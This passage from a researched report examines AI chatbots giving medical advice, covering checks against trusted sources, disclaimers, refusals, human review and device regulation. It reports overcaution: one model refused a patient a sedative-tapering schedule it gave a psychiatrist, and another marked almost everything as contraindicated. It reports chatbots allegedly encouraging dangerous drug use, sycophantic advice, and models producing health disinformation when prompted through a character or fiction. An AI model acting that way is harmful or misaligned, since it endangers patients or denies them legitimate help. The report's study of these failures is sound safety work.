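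Another suit concerns Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose on 31 May 2025. His parents' lawyers allege in Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that he followed ChatGPT's medical advice after it had spent months encouraging increasingly dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's response was much the same as in the Wan case. It told Bloomberg Law, in *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*, that the conversations took place on an earlier version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is not a substitute for medical care.

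The Winters, Rosenthal and Nelson suits were also undecided when these outlets reported them. A complaint presents one side's account, and that side's lawyers choose which messages to quote. The full conversations could contain warnings that the plaintiffs left out, or further advice that strengthens the case against OpenAI.

OpenAI's point about older versions may be right about how its current models behave, but it doesn't show whether an older one caused harm.

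### What individual cases can and can't show

A well-documented case can show how harm could happen. The published messages show that ChatGPT would help a patient change a dose without her doctor's knowledge, so its safeguards could fail in that way. The case also gives developers and doctors a specific failure to test for.

Individual cases can't show how common the harm is. Chen and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, about 230 million people discuss health with ChatGPT each week, so even a very rare failure could affect many people. But nobody has a count of those harmed. A family may never look through a relative's conversations, and a doctor may not ask about them. Smaller harms, such as a patient abandoning a drug because a chatbot overstated its price, are unlikely to reach a court or a medical journal.

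With so many users, some will also fall seriously ill or die soon after asking a chatbot about their health, whatever it tells them. Judging the chatbot's effect requires comparing what happened with what the same person would have done without it. Wan might have reduced her dose anyway, found a similar plan on a forum, or told her doctor that the drug was affecting her speech and received a safer alternative. It isn't possible to tell from her messages which of these would have happened.

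The cases also have different gaps in their evidence. Doctors could measure the bromide in the man who poisoned himself with it, but they never saw the conversation. The cause of Wan's death is disputed, although many of the messages survive.

### Evidence of benefit

Lawsuits and case reports rarely include people who avoided harm because of good advice, so they make chatbots look worse than they are. Fowler partly corrects for this in *Doctor warns ChatGPT's medical advice swings from 'perfect 10' to 'scary'*. He picked 12 real health conversations from a collection of 47,000 that The Washington Post had compiled, and asked Robert Wachter, chair of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, to grade them out of ten.

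Wachter gave four answers a perfect score and four a failing one, with an average of 6.5. He gave a perfect score to an answer about an uncommon liver problem, and said he would have got that question wrong himself. He gave another to an answer about a cough. The user had described the symptoms, their severity and when they began, and ChatGPT listed likely causes and the changes that should prompt a call to a doctor.

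The worst answer was to a user who asked for a funny message telling a man with a testicular tumour why fenbendazole, a dog dewormer, and ivermectin, another antiparasitic drug, might help. ChatGPT wrote one that presented the drugs as worth looking into. It didn't mention that standard treatment cures about 95% of testicular cancers, according to Wachter, who gave the answer one out of ten. A newer version added that there was very little evidence in humans, but Wachter would have given it only three because it also left out the cure rate. That omission was the largest danger in both versions, since a patient who didn't know the disease was curable might try the unproven drugs first.

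Fowler also repeated a question about a friend who had fainted with abdominal pain. In November 2025, the latest ChatGPT still didn't ask how the friend was feeling, but it now recommended going straight to an emergency department. Wachter raised his score from six to seven.

The average is weak evidence about ChatGPT in general because it reflects one doctor's opinion of 12 conversations that a journalist had chosen. The users had made these conversations public through shareable links, and people may be less likely to share their most worrying ones. Nobody checked what the users did next. Wachter doubted that a person without medical training could tell a very good answer from a very bad one, which is consistent with the results of the trust experiments.

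Doctors who study AI still see good uses for it. Wachter told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing" for people who struggle to afford or reach a doctor. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor at Harvard Medical School, advised against using a chatbot to judge an emergency but recommended using one to prepare for an appointment or to understand it afterwards. The Sichuan experiment gives his recommendation some support, because doctors there reported that patients with access to the chatbot described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better.

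### Who is most exposed

People without a doctor face the greatest risk from a wrong answer because nobody is likely to catch it, though they may also gain the most from a right one. In the NOHARM test, even the weakest AI system was safer than doing nothing, which is sometimes what a poor patient would otherwise do. The balance of risk and benefit is worse for someone who could see a doctor but asks a chatbot instead.

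People with chronic illnesses can act on a wrong answer more easily than healthy people because they already have the medicines. Someone with epilepsy who reads a wrong dose of lamotrigine, for example, may have several weeks' supply at home. Patients with chronic illnesses also tend to take more medicines, and the model that reviewed English patients' records did worst with those on 15 or more. They have more reasons to change a treatment too, such as side effects or cost. Stopping a drug requires no prescription or payment, so a pharmacist has no chance to intervene.

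Long conversations may add another risk, because a person who returns every day and sends thousands of messages has many chances to reveal what they hope to hear. *Tailored to you* cites research in which models' personal advice was more sycophantic than advice from people. The ChatGPT Health study also suggests that a relative's opinion, mentioned in passing, can change the advice. Someone as isolated as Wan may have few people nearby to disagree.

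There is much less evidence about long conversations than about single questions. Most audits use one question and one answer, and Luettgau and colleagues' conversations lasted 20 minutes. None of these studies could reproduce a relationship like Wan's, in which a patient discussed the same illness, medicines and worries with a chatbot for more than two years.

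## Can checking against trusted sources prevent these errors?

Checking against trusted sources can remove many wrong drug names and doses and restore some missing warnings, but only when the sources contain the fact and the program finds it. The evidence on medicines comes from several tests, most of them small and done with older models. No known study has tested such checks on diet information for patients or on the prices patients pay.

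### The procedure

A full check verifies each specific detail, such as a drug brand, diet or cost, as a separate claim. Several systems do part of this, but no known system does all of it.

1. List the specifics in the draft answer, including each medicine, dose, food rule and price.
2. Match each medicine to an entry in a standard drug list, such as RxNorm in the United States, to find its active ingredient.
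3. Fetch the current label for that medicine in the user's country.
4. Compare the label's uses, doses and warnings with the draft and with everything the user has mentioned, such as age, pregnancy, illnesses and other medicines.
5. Compare each food rule with a current guideline for the user's disease.
6. Look up each price for a stated place, date and insurance plan.
7. Remove whatever contradicts its source, and mark whatever has no source.

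The second step needs a real lookup because a model can name the right medicine but give the wrong identifier for it. *Navigating the potential and pitfalls of large language models* describes a study in which dermatologists approved 98.87% of ChatGPT's medication suggestions but found errors in the standard drug codes.

### A worked example

Suppose a woman in Ohio tells a chatbot that she is pregnant, has advanced kidney disease and has no insurance, and asks how to treat her high blood pressure. The chatbot drafts the following answer, invented for this example.

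Checking against trusted sources can catch many of these errors, but checking each claim separately can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose an AI-generated page on high blood pressure says that ramipril is sold as Zestril, that patients should take 10 mg once a day, that they should replace table salt with a potassium salt substitute, and that ramipril costs $4 a month. Drug labels would show that Zestril is lisinopril, a different drug, and that the usual starting dose of ramipril for high blood pressure is 2.5 mg. The salt advice could pass a separate check because potassium salt substitutes can lower blood pressure. But ramipril can raise potassium levels, and adding a potassium salt substitute can raise them dangerously, so the diet advice must also be checked against the drug's warnings. The price needs a current, local source because it varies by pharmacy and changes over time.

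The pharmacy price in the table is also invented.

| Draft | What the check finds | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Zestril is ramipril | Zestril is lisinopril, a related drug; the US brand of ramipril is Altace | Remove the brand |
| 10 mg once a day | The US label allows up to 20 mg a day for most people, but only 5 mg for those with badly impaired kidneys | Remove the dose |
| Nothing about pregnancy | The label has a boxed warning that ramipril can injure or kill a fetus | Remove the recommendation and add the warning |
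| Potassium salt substitute | Advanced kidney disease and ramipril can both raise potassium to dangerous levels | Remove the advice and add a warning |
| $4 a month | A Columbus pharmacy quotes $15 for 30 capsules without insurance on 5 December 2026 | Remove the price, or replace it with the dated quote |

The pregnancy warning makes the other corrections to the drug advice irrelevant. A program that corrected only the brand and the dose would still have recommended a drug that could kill the fetus.

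It would also have missed the warning if it had searched only the label's Contraindications section, which doesn't mention pregnancy. This is a common problem. When Rayeed and colleagues searched US labels for contraindications recorded in a drug database, they found 22.9% of them anywhere in the label but only 2.6% in the Contraindications section. Most of those found outside that section were in boxed warnings, precautions and advice for specific groups of patients.

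After the check, the woman has one general sentence and two warnings. She still doesn't know which blood pressure medicine she can take, and a new draft that named one would need the same check. If she hadn't mentioned her pregnancy, the check would have corrected the brand and dose but left ramipril in the draft.

### Finding the details

Models find drug names in text much more reliably than doses. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking*, published in June 2026, compared nine models on patients' posts that doctors had annotated. F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when a model misses items or extracts wrong ones, ranged from 0.89 to 0.97 for drug names but only from 0.52 to 0.75 for doses. A chatbot's answers are probably easier to search because they are tidier than patients' posts, but a full check also has to cover what the patient wrote.

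The researchers used one of these models to build a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a "causes" link from sertraline to nausea. Each link leads back to its source, so the system can distinguish a Reddit anecdote from a report to the FDA. When someone asks a question, one program identifies the medicine and another identifies what the person wants to know. Others search the sources, summarise and compare the results, and check the draft answer against safety rules.

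The study didn't test whether the resulting answers were safe or useful. The graph is also the wrong source for checking a dose, because its official material is side-effect reports submitted to the FDA. These reports don't establish approved doses and can't prove that a drug caused a reaction.

### Answering from a trusted source

A developer can also fetch the trusted text first and have the model answer from it, a method called retrieval. Retrieval works best when the source is narrow and closely matches the question.

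*Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury* (Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that retrieves information from LiverTox, a US government reference on how more than 1,300 medicines affect the liver. If a question named a drug, the system searched only that drug's entry. Three liver specialists scored answers to 25 questions without knowing which system had written them. GPT-4o averaged 4.47 out of 5 with retrieval and 3.67 without it. The specialists found no hallucinations in the 100 answers from four models with retrieval.

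The researchers also told GPT-4o to rely on LiverTox without giving it the text. It scored 3.47, no better than without that instruction, and it attributed false ratings to the database. For example, it listed phenytoin, an epilepsy drug, as having a LiverTox rating of C for its likelihood of causing liver injury, when the real rating is A, the highest. Naming a source in an answer therefore doesn't prove that the model used it.

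That test favoured retrieval, because the specialists chose questions that suited LiverTox and marked the answers against it. The *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* gives a similar caution about its own result. Retrieval raised a model's score from 52% to 66%, but the researchers knew what the questions were like when they chose the sources.

Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, tested questions closer to what patients ask, such as "Can a pregnant woman take Adone tablets?" The questions were in Korean and used local product names. The system searched South Korea's official database of medicines that are unsafe in pregnancy, for children or in combination. Each group had 100 questions, half of them about a contraindicated use.

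| Subject | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4o mini with the database | Contraindicated uses wrongly cleared with the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy | 52% correct | 94% correct | 5 of 50 |
| Children | 50% correct | 92% correct | 6 of 50 |
| Drug combinations | 51% correct | 79% correct | 21 of 50 |

The paper's abstract gives 89% for drug combinations, but its detailed counts support 79%.

The scores for GPT-4o mini alone are consistent with a model that called almost everything contraindicated. Retrieval made it far more useful, but replaced excessive caution with some false reassurance. Because the database lists only contraindications, the system assumed a medicine was allowed when the search found nothing. It cleared 66 drug pairs this way, including 21 (32%) that patients should not take together. Telling users that the search found no entry would be safer than telling them that the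 combination is safe.

US drug labels have a similar limitation. Rayeed and colleagues gave three small models a passage from either ordinary prose or a label. When the label named the condition, using it raised accuracy on contraindications from 40.0% to 55.8%. When the label didn't name it, accuracy was 4.9 percentage points lower than with prose. The label didn't name the condition in 211 of the 346 questions, so overall accuracy rose by only about three points.

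In one published example, MedicalOS, the agent system that looks up drug labels in DailyMed, recommends the antibiotic clarithromycin for pneumonia at 250 mg every 12 hours for 7 to 14 days. It also lists cautions and side effects and links to the label, so a clinician can quickly check the dose.

But Zhu and Wu only counted how many medicines the system listed, which was the intended three in 202 of 214 cases, and didn't grade the recommendations. A label can confirm that a drug treats pneumonia, but not that it is the best choice for a particular patient. DailyMed is also a US source, and MedicalOS can use Wikipedia instead. Rayeed and colleagues cite a 2014 study in which more than a third of Wikipedia's drug articles had not been updated within a year of an FDA safety warning.

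### When retrieval makes answers worse

Retrieval can lower accuracy if the program searches a large, mixed library. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts examined answers to 200 questions, half of them from real patients. Two older models, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, answered with and without passages from research abstracts, guidelines, textbooks and Wikipedia.

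Only 22% of the 16 passages fetched for each question were relevant. Together, the passages covered a third of the facts that a good answer needed. The models also chose poorly among them. GPT-4o, for example, used about half of the relevant passages, and more than half of all the passages it used were irrelevant. With retrieval, factual accuracy fell by up to 6% and completeness by up to 5%.

When the researchers removed irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, Llama's score on one set of medical exam questions rose by 12%, and GPT-4o's scores on two sets rose by 3.4% and 6.6%. Rao and colleagues had avoided much of the problem by searching only the entry for the drug in the question.

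Retrieving the right facts may not be enough when a task requires judgement about a patient. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) placed 91 prescribing errors in 40 constructed hospital cases. Retrieval improved every model except the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which found 51% of the errors without it and 49% with it. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text may have conflicted with what the model had learned, or that the cases needed more complex reasoning than retrieval could support.

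Retrieval may help weaker models more. In *Large Language Model–Generated Patient Instructions for Prescriptions in Primary Health Care*, it made Llama 3.1-8B's instructions more complete, but the improvement in correctness was not statistically significant.

### Checking a finished draft

The closest test of the full procedure used heart disease guidelines instead of drug labels. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split each answer into claims and compared them with passages from four European guidelines. GPT-5.4 then rewrote any claim GPT-4.1-mini rejected, up to three times. The researchers ran this process three times with each of four search methods, producing 1,920 final answers.

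Masimov and colleagues reviewed all 606 claims that the checker rejected on the first pass, and a doctor confirmed which ones were real errors. In most studies of this kind, researchers instead assume that the checker is right.

| What the rejected claim turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 284 |
| Consistent with the guideline | 235 |
| Correct according to another source | 50 |
| Based on a different edition of the guideline | 37 |

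Deleting every rejected claim would therefore have removed 284 errors along with 285 correct claims. Rewriting rejected claims can add errors, because a model may change a correct statement to a wrong one when the checker wrongly rejects it. Among the claims the checker still rejected in the final answers, 49 were real errors, and rewriting had introduced 17 of them (35%). That is a good reason to remove or mark a doubtful dose instead of asking a model to correct it.

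The paper's main result, that 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, counts only errors in claims that the checker was still rejecting. To estimate how many errors the checker had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims without seeing the models' verdicts. The results suggest that about 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, or roughly one missed error for every four answers. The sample was small, so the true figure could be anywhere from one for every 20 answers to one for every two.

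The missed errors were small changes to rules or numbers, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. A second check by a stronger model would have rejected three of the five wrong claims in the doctor's sample. Combining three runs of the original check caught 71% to 80% of the known errors, compared with 36% to 41% for a single run. Each run cost less than two cents per answer, but extra runs are likely to produce more false alarms.

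### Why similar wording isn't enough

Reviewing every claim by hand is slow, so many researchers use software to measure how close an answer is in meaning to a reference text. Zhu and Wu measured MedicalOS's diagnoses this way. The method works poorly for specifics, since an answer that differs from the reference only in the dose can still score as a close match.

Sakib, Chisty and Zhang (2026) address this in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* with the VB-Score, which measures four qualities separately and then combines them:

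VB-Score = 0.30 × matching medical terms + 0.30 × similar meaning + 0.25 × consistency with the reference + 0.15 × matching lists

One study tested GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 48 health topics, using pages from public health bodies and the Mayo Clinic as references. The models' answers averaged 51.6% for similarity in meaning to the references but only 6.2% for matching terms, which include drug names, doses and symptoms. For example, GPT-4's definition of high blood pressure was correct but left out most of the clinical detail on the reference page, so it scored 73% for meaning and 3% for terms.

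The 6.2% score seems to measure choice of words as well as missing information, so it doesn't mean that the other details were wrong. The score treats "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" as different terms, and in a trial the software found only 78 of 127 terms that people had marked as important. The score for terms stayed below 10% even when the researchers gave the models the reference text.

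The paper's claims about retrieval are also unreliable. It reports a 27.5% improvement for GPT-4, but the printed scores, 0.271 and 0.307, differ by only 13%. Scoring specific details separately is still a good idea, but the software must recognise synonyms and distinguish a missing dose from a wrong one.

### What a check can't settle

Even a perfect check against a label can't account for facts the patient hasn't mentioned. Masimov and colleagues' system automatically classed claims about the individual patient as unverifiable. It could check the threshold at which a guideline recommends treatment, but not whether the patient had reached it.

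A chatbot could reduce this problem by asking questions based on a medicine's label before naming the medicine. For ramipril, these include whether the person is pregnant, has kidney disease or has ever had severe swelling of the face or throat. The check still depends on the person answering correctly and the model applying the label properly. In the painkiller test, GPT-5.6-terra approved some prohibited doses even when given the label facts.

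There may be no exact rule to check diet advice against, as with the mineral limits for dialysis patients. Even without a guideline, a program that looked up each food in a nutrient database and added up the amounts could correct many of the false potassium totals in those patients' meal plans. Someone would still need to confirm each patient's daily limit.

Prices are the hardest to verify because many are not public. A pharmacy or coupon website can supply a dated price for someone paying without insurance. To verify an insured patient's price, the program would need access to the patient's insurance account. Without it, the program can only explain the calculation and mark the result as an estimate.

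### Declining to answer

A system can decline to answer when a check finds no support for a detail. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) describes a retrieval-based urology system that refused to answer a question about Aadhises, an invented disease. Chatbots that searched the open web for bixonimania, another invented disease, were less protected because they could find the fake papers about it.

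When a model abstains, the user gets no answer, and sometimes that answer would have been correct. Abstention also doesn't guarantee that the remaining answers are right. In Rayeed and colleagues' harder test, Granite-3.1-8B declined most of the questions about contraindications, yet only about 39% of the answers it gave were correct. Relying on a model to abstain when it would be wrong is therefore a weak safeguard, at least with small models.

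Rayeed and colleagues suggest that the system use the retrieved text to decide whether to answer. If the text mentions the exact condition, the system answers and cites the sentence. If it mentions only a broader group of diseases, the system searches for the specific type. If it mentions neither, the system doesn't answer and tells the user which source it searched. The user then knows where to look next and is less likely to assume that the lack of a warning means something is safe. The researchers haven't yet tested the complete design.

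### Leaving brands and prices out

The simplest alternative is to leave out the details that most often cause problems. Using only generic names prevents mix-ups between brands such as Zestril and Altace, or between one country's brand and another's. But a patient who knows a medicine only as Tylenol may not realise that a warning about acetaminophen applies to it. The system could avoid most of this confusion by giving the generic name first and adding a brand name only when the user has mentioned it or the system has checked it for their country.

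Leaving out prices does less harm, because a figure that ignores the patient's insurance is often wrong for them. It mainly hurts people deciding whether they can afford treatment, who may give up on it without any cost information. A chatbot can still tell them whether a generic exists and what to ask the pharmacy or insurer.

The same approach would be dangerous for warnings, because readers are unlikely to notice that one is missing. A system that can't verify a warning should keep it and mark it as unconfirmed, since an unnecessary call to a pharmacist is usually much less harmful to the patient than a missed contraindication.

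## Do warnings, human review and regulation protect patients?

Each of these safeguards prevents some harm, but none reliably stops an ordinary chatbot from giving a patient a wrong dose or leaving out a contraindication. Several experiments have tested warnings, though the strongest experiments weren't about health. One careful study has tested refusals. There is hardly any evidence on whether human review or regulation protects people who use chatbots at home, and no known study has tested any of these safeguards on price information.

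### Do chatbots still warn people?

Two studies of 2025 models seem to contradict each other. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, looking for explicit statements that the model is not a medical professional. These statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, but in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) found that 97% of 908 answers from four models in July 2025 included advice to consult a professional.

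Both results can be right because the studies counted different things. The second study counted advice such as "See your doctor if the pain gets worse" as a referral, but Sharma and colleagues excluded it. Chatbots seem to have mostly stopped writing "I am not a doctor" but still write "see a doctor", which is probably more useful because it gives the reader something to do.

The questions also differed. Reis and colleagues used only messages from people with undiagnosed symptoms who hadn't yet seen a doctor, so a referral was the obvious advice. It is less obvious for someone who already has a diagnosis and asks about a dose, and explicit disclaimers were rarest on that kind of question. Across all years, Sharma and colleagues found them in 2.5% of answers about medication safety and interactions, compared with 14.1% of answers about symptoms and treatment. Even GPT-3.5 Turbo included one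 in only 0.3% of its answers about medicines, but in 80.7% of those about mental health.

Whether a model adds a disclaimer can depend as much on the format of a question as on its subject. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, Claude 4.5 Sonnet put a disclaimer on all 25 of its text answers about low back pain but on none of its five answers to questions with images.

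Disclaimers would still help if they appeared mainly on dangerous answers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* tested this with ten invented eye emergencies. For DeepSeek R1, there was almost no correlation between how often the answers about a case included a disclaimer and how often they were potentially harmful. Users of that model therefore could not rely on disclaimers to identify the riskier answers.

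### Do warnings change what people do?

ChatGPT's standard warning has been "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested this warning in a randomised experiment with 603 Americans. Most of them read a misleading article, written with ChatGPT, arguing that tax cuts for the rich benefit everyone. One group then saw the warning, which had no significant effect on their trust in AI or on how much they relied on the article's claims.

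A longer explanation of why AI makes mistakes, shown before the article, lowered people's general trust in AI but didn't significantly reduce their reliance on the article. In a second experiment, correcting the misleading claims reduced their influence, and adding the explanation eliminated it. Each group in the first experiment had only about 100 people, so the study could have missed a small benefit from the warning. The researchers chose economics partly to avoid exposing people to harmful health claims, and readers may be more careful about medicines. But the results suggest a note correcting the dose in an answer would do more good than a general warning below it.

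Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, found a similar gap between opinions and decisions. Their 2,610 participants talked to a version of GPT-4o, instructed to take the user's side, about a real personal conflict. A banner stating that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A banner warning that it might agree with users even when they were wrong made people trust it slightly less. That warning didn't clearly change whether they thought they were in the right or intended to make amends, although the results don't rule out a small effect. The study is indirect evidence about how a warning would affect a patient who wants a chatbot to agree that they can stop a medicine.

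In the most relevant but also the weakest health study, *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 invented exchanges about problems such as chest pain and heartburn. When an answer had a disclaimer, between 50.4% and 88.7% of participants would seek a second opinion, depending on the answer. The highest figure was for a false claim that heartburn is never dangerous, which 76.5% of participants recognised as inaccurate. About 88% wanted a second opinion on two inaccurate answers that had no disclaimer.

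People's own judgement of the advice may therefore have mattered more than the disclaimer. If so, a disclaimer would do little to protect patients from a wrong dose that looks normal. The study can't settle this, because the researchers didn't vary accuracy and disclaimers independently and the disclaimers' wording differed.

A disclaimer can also protect whoever runs the chatbot. Céline Gounder, a doctor and medical journalist, has health chatbots on her website. The terms in her *chat with my video avatar* warn that the information may be incomplete, outdated or inaccurate, and make users responsible for how they interpret it. The warning describes the technology honestly, but it leaves the checking to users, who are the least able to do it.

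### What refusals prevent

One safeguard is for chatbots to refuse requests for false health claims. Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, tested six platforms in late November 2025. They sent each one 90 requests for disinformation, such as claims that alkaline diets cure cancer and that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, cures COVID-19. A third of the requests were direct, a third used a character and a third used a fictional setting.

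The table shows how many answers presented the false claim as fact, without a correction or a clear disclaimer.

| Platform and model | Direct (of 30) | Character (of 30) | Fiction (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 | 30 | 28 |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 | 10 | 25 |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 | 21 | 25 |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 | 28 | 24 |

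Gemini refused every direct request for disinformation but produced it in response to 58 of 60 indirect ones. Copilot did worse than in a 2023 version of the test, when it refused every direct request, so a platform's safeguards can get worse as well as better when its developer changes the model. The test covered six topics in English, and developers have since released newer models.

These refusals mainly protect people other than the requester. Someone who asks for a fake article about a cancer cure usually knows it is false and wants to publish it, which puts the patients who later read it at risk.

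Refusing such requests does little to prevent errors in answers to ordinary questions, because the system has to recognise that a request is harmful. If someone asks for the starting dose of ramipril and the model gives the wrong one, neither the question nor the answer looks like disinformation, so a disinformation filter would miss the error. Only a check of the answer itself could catch it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused all 90 requests in this test, but it was also one of the three models in the phenylketonuria test, where most of the diets fell short of the prescription.

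Broader refusals would prevent more errors but also block useful advice. Claude Opus, for example, gave a psychiatrist a schedule for reducing a sedative but refused to give a patient the same schedule.

Refusals can also be arbitrary. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that refusals to recommend remedies varied with the chatbot and the date, and seemed to depend more on changes to the software than on the patient's complaint. The researchers could often get around the refusals.

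### Human review and the Utah pilot

A doctor can catch mistakes that the model doesn't detect. In October 2026, a state-approved pilot in Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin, and human oversight decreases in stages (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

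| Patients | What a physician does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The short list may be the better protection. For instance, it excludes isotretinoin, an oral acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, so the AI can't prescribe it even if it misunderstands the patient and the doctor is careless. But some topical acne treatments are also unsuitable in pregnancy, so the system still needs to ask the right questions and use the answers.

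One hundred patients are too few to reliably reveal rare mistakes. If the AI makes a serious error with one patient in 200, a doctor reviewing the first 100 patients has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of seeing no such error. Over 500 patients, that chance falls to about 8%. The second stage is therefore much more likely to expose the problem, but by then the affected patient may already have used the treatment.

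The last stage protects individual patients least, because if a physician checks one prescription in 20, nobody checks the other 19. Sampling is useful mainly for spotting patterns, such as more errors after an AI update. No known study has reported the pilot's results yet.

Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medicines for chronic conditions. Renewals are easier because a doctor has already chosen the drug and dose, but riskier because the patient may have become pregnant or developed kidney disease since then.

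Human review also depends on the reviewer's attention. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* notes that the FDA warns about automation bias, clinicians' tendency to rely too heavily on software, especially when time is short. The community health workers in India often followed a chatbot's incorrect advice. But in the English test of medication reviews, an experienced clinician with the patients' records found many faults in the model's advice. A doctor with a few seconds and only the AI's summary would probably find fewer, and missing warnings would be especially easy to overlook.

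### Custom medical chatbots

OpenAI also lets people build custom versions of ChatGPT and offer them in an online store, often with names that suggest medical expertise. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical versions in January 2026, including 690 from one creator.

The researchers tested 1,500 chatbots, including the 1,000 most used. They gave each one a diagnostic question from a medical exam five times, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the answers from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.92, but about a quarter of the chatbots scored 0.8 or lower.

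The score combines factual accuracy with completeness, citations and reasoning, so a correct answer could lose marks for poor sourcing. It therefore doesn't show that a quarter of the answers were wrong. Five chatbots received zero because they refused to diagnose, which may have been the safest response. The test didn't cover doses, diets or prices.

Popularity was a poor guide for patients choosing a chatbot. Among the 1,000 most used, the correlation between the score and the number of conversations was −0.03, which is practically no relationship. User reviews were no better as a guide, and 91% of the chatbots in the whole collection had no ratings.

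Ogundoyin and colleagues also had Gemini compare each chatbot's name, description and suggested questions with OpenAI's usage policies. It flagged 49.8% of the chatbots as likely violations, with rates of 54.3% in the most used group and 33.6% in the least used. OpenAI's policies are vague, so the researchers had to write more exact criteria. A flagged chatbot may also still give good answers. But the store's review evidently lets through many products that a stricter reviewer would question.

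Of the 170 medical chatbots that could exchange data with outside services, only 73 had a privacy policy that the researchers could open.

### When is a chatbot a medical device?

In both the United States and the European Union, which rules apply to software depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A general chatbot and an approved medical app can therefore fall under very different rules, even though a wrong dose from either is equally dangerous.

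The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act covers products intended to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease. Section 520(o), an amendment that Nixon Peabody's *For 2026 FDA signals shifts in digital health framework* (2026) traces to the 21st Century Cures Act, excludes some software. Two relevant exclusions are for software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with treating a disease, and software that supports health professionals, who must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

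An app that tells patients which dose to take doesn't qualify for the second exclusion, because patients aren't health professionals. General chatbots usually avoid device regulation because their developers offer them as tools for any subject and state that they don't replace medical care. Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, notes that most consumer uses of these systems fall outside the FDA's device rules. A product sold specifically for health, such as ChatGPT Health, is harder to classify.

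The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) uses a similar test. Software is a device if the manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis, prediction, monitoring or treatment. General-purpose software is not a device, even when used in health care, and neither is software for lifestyle and wellbeing. The EU is stricter about software that advises doctors. Under the regulation's Rule 11, software that supplies information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa or higher, and an outside body must assess it before sale. If a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm, the software is in class III, the highest class.

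The table applies these rules to invented products. Regulators would look at the details of each one.

| Product and stated purpose | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot for any subject | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| An app that suggests healthy meals, with no mention of disease | Probably not a device | Probably not a device |
| An app that tells diabetes patients how much insulin to take | Device | Device |
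| Software that suggests a treatment to a doctor and explains why | Often not a device | Usually a device |

The healthy-meals app shows a weakness in this approach, because a meal plan that is harmless for most users could contain too much potassium for someone with kidney failure, even if the app never mentions kidneys. Faegre Drinker's *Key Updates in FDA's 2026 General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) advises companies to check that their claims concern general wellness and not specific diseases. A company that follows this advice could keep its product outside device regulation without making its meal plans safer for sick people.

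### What the FDA changed in 2026

In January, the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions. The agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a health care provider, according to The National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). It still classifies software for time-critical decisions as a device. These changes mostly affect products for professionals, so they do little to clarify how the rules apply when a patient asks ChatGPT about a dose.

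FDA commissioner Martin Makary presented the revisions as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote AI innovation. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that neither document specifically mentions AI. They also consider it unusual that the agency made such substantial changes without first asking for public comment.

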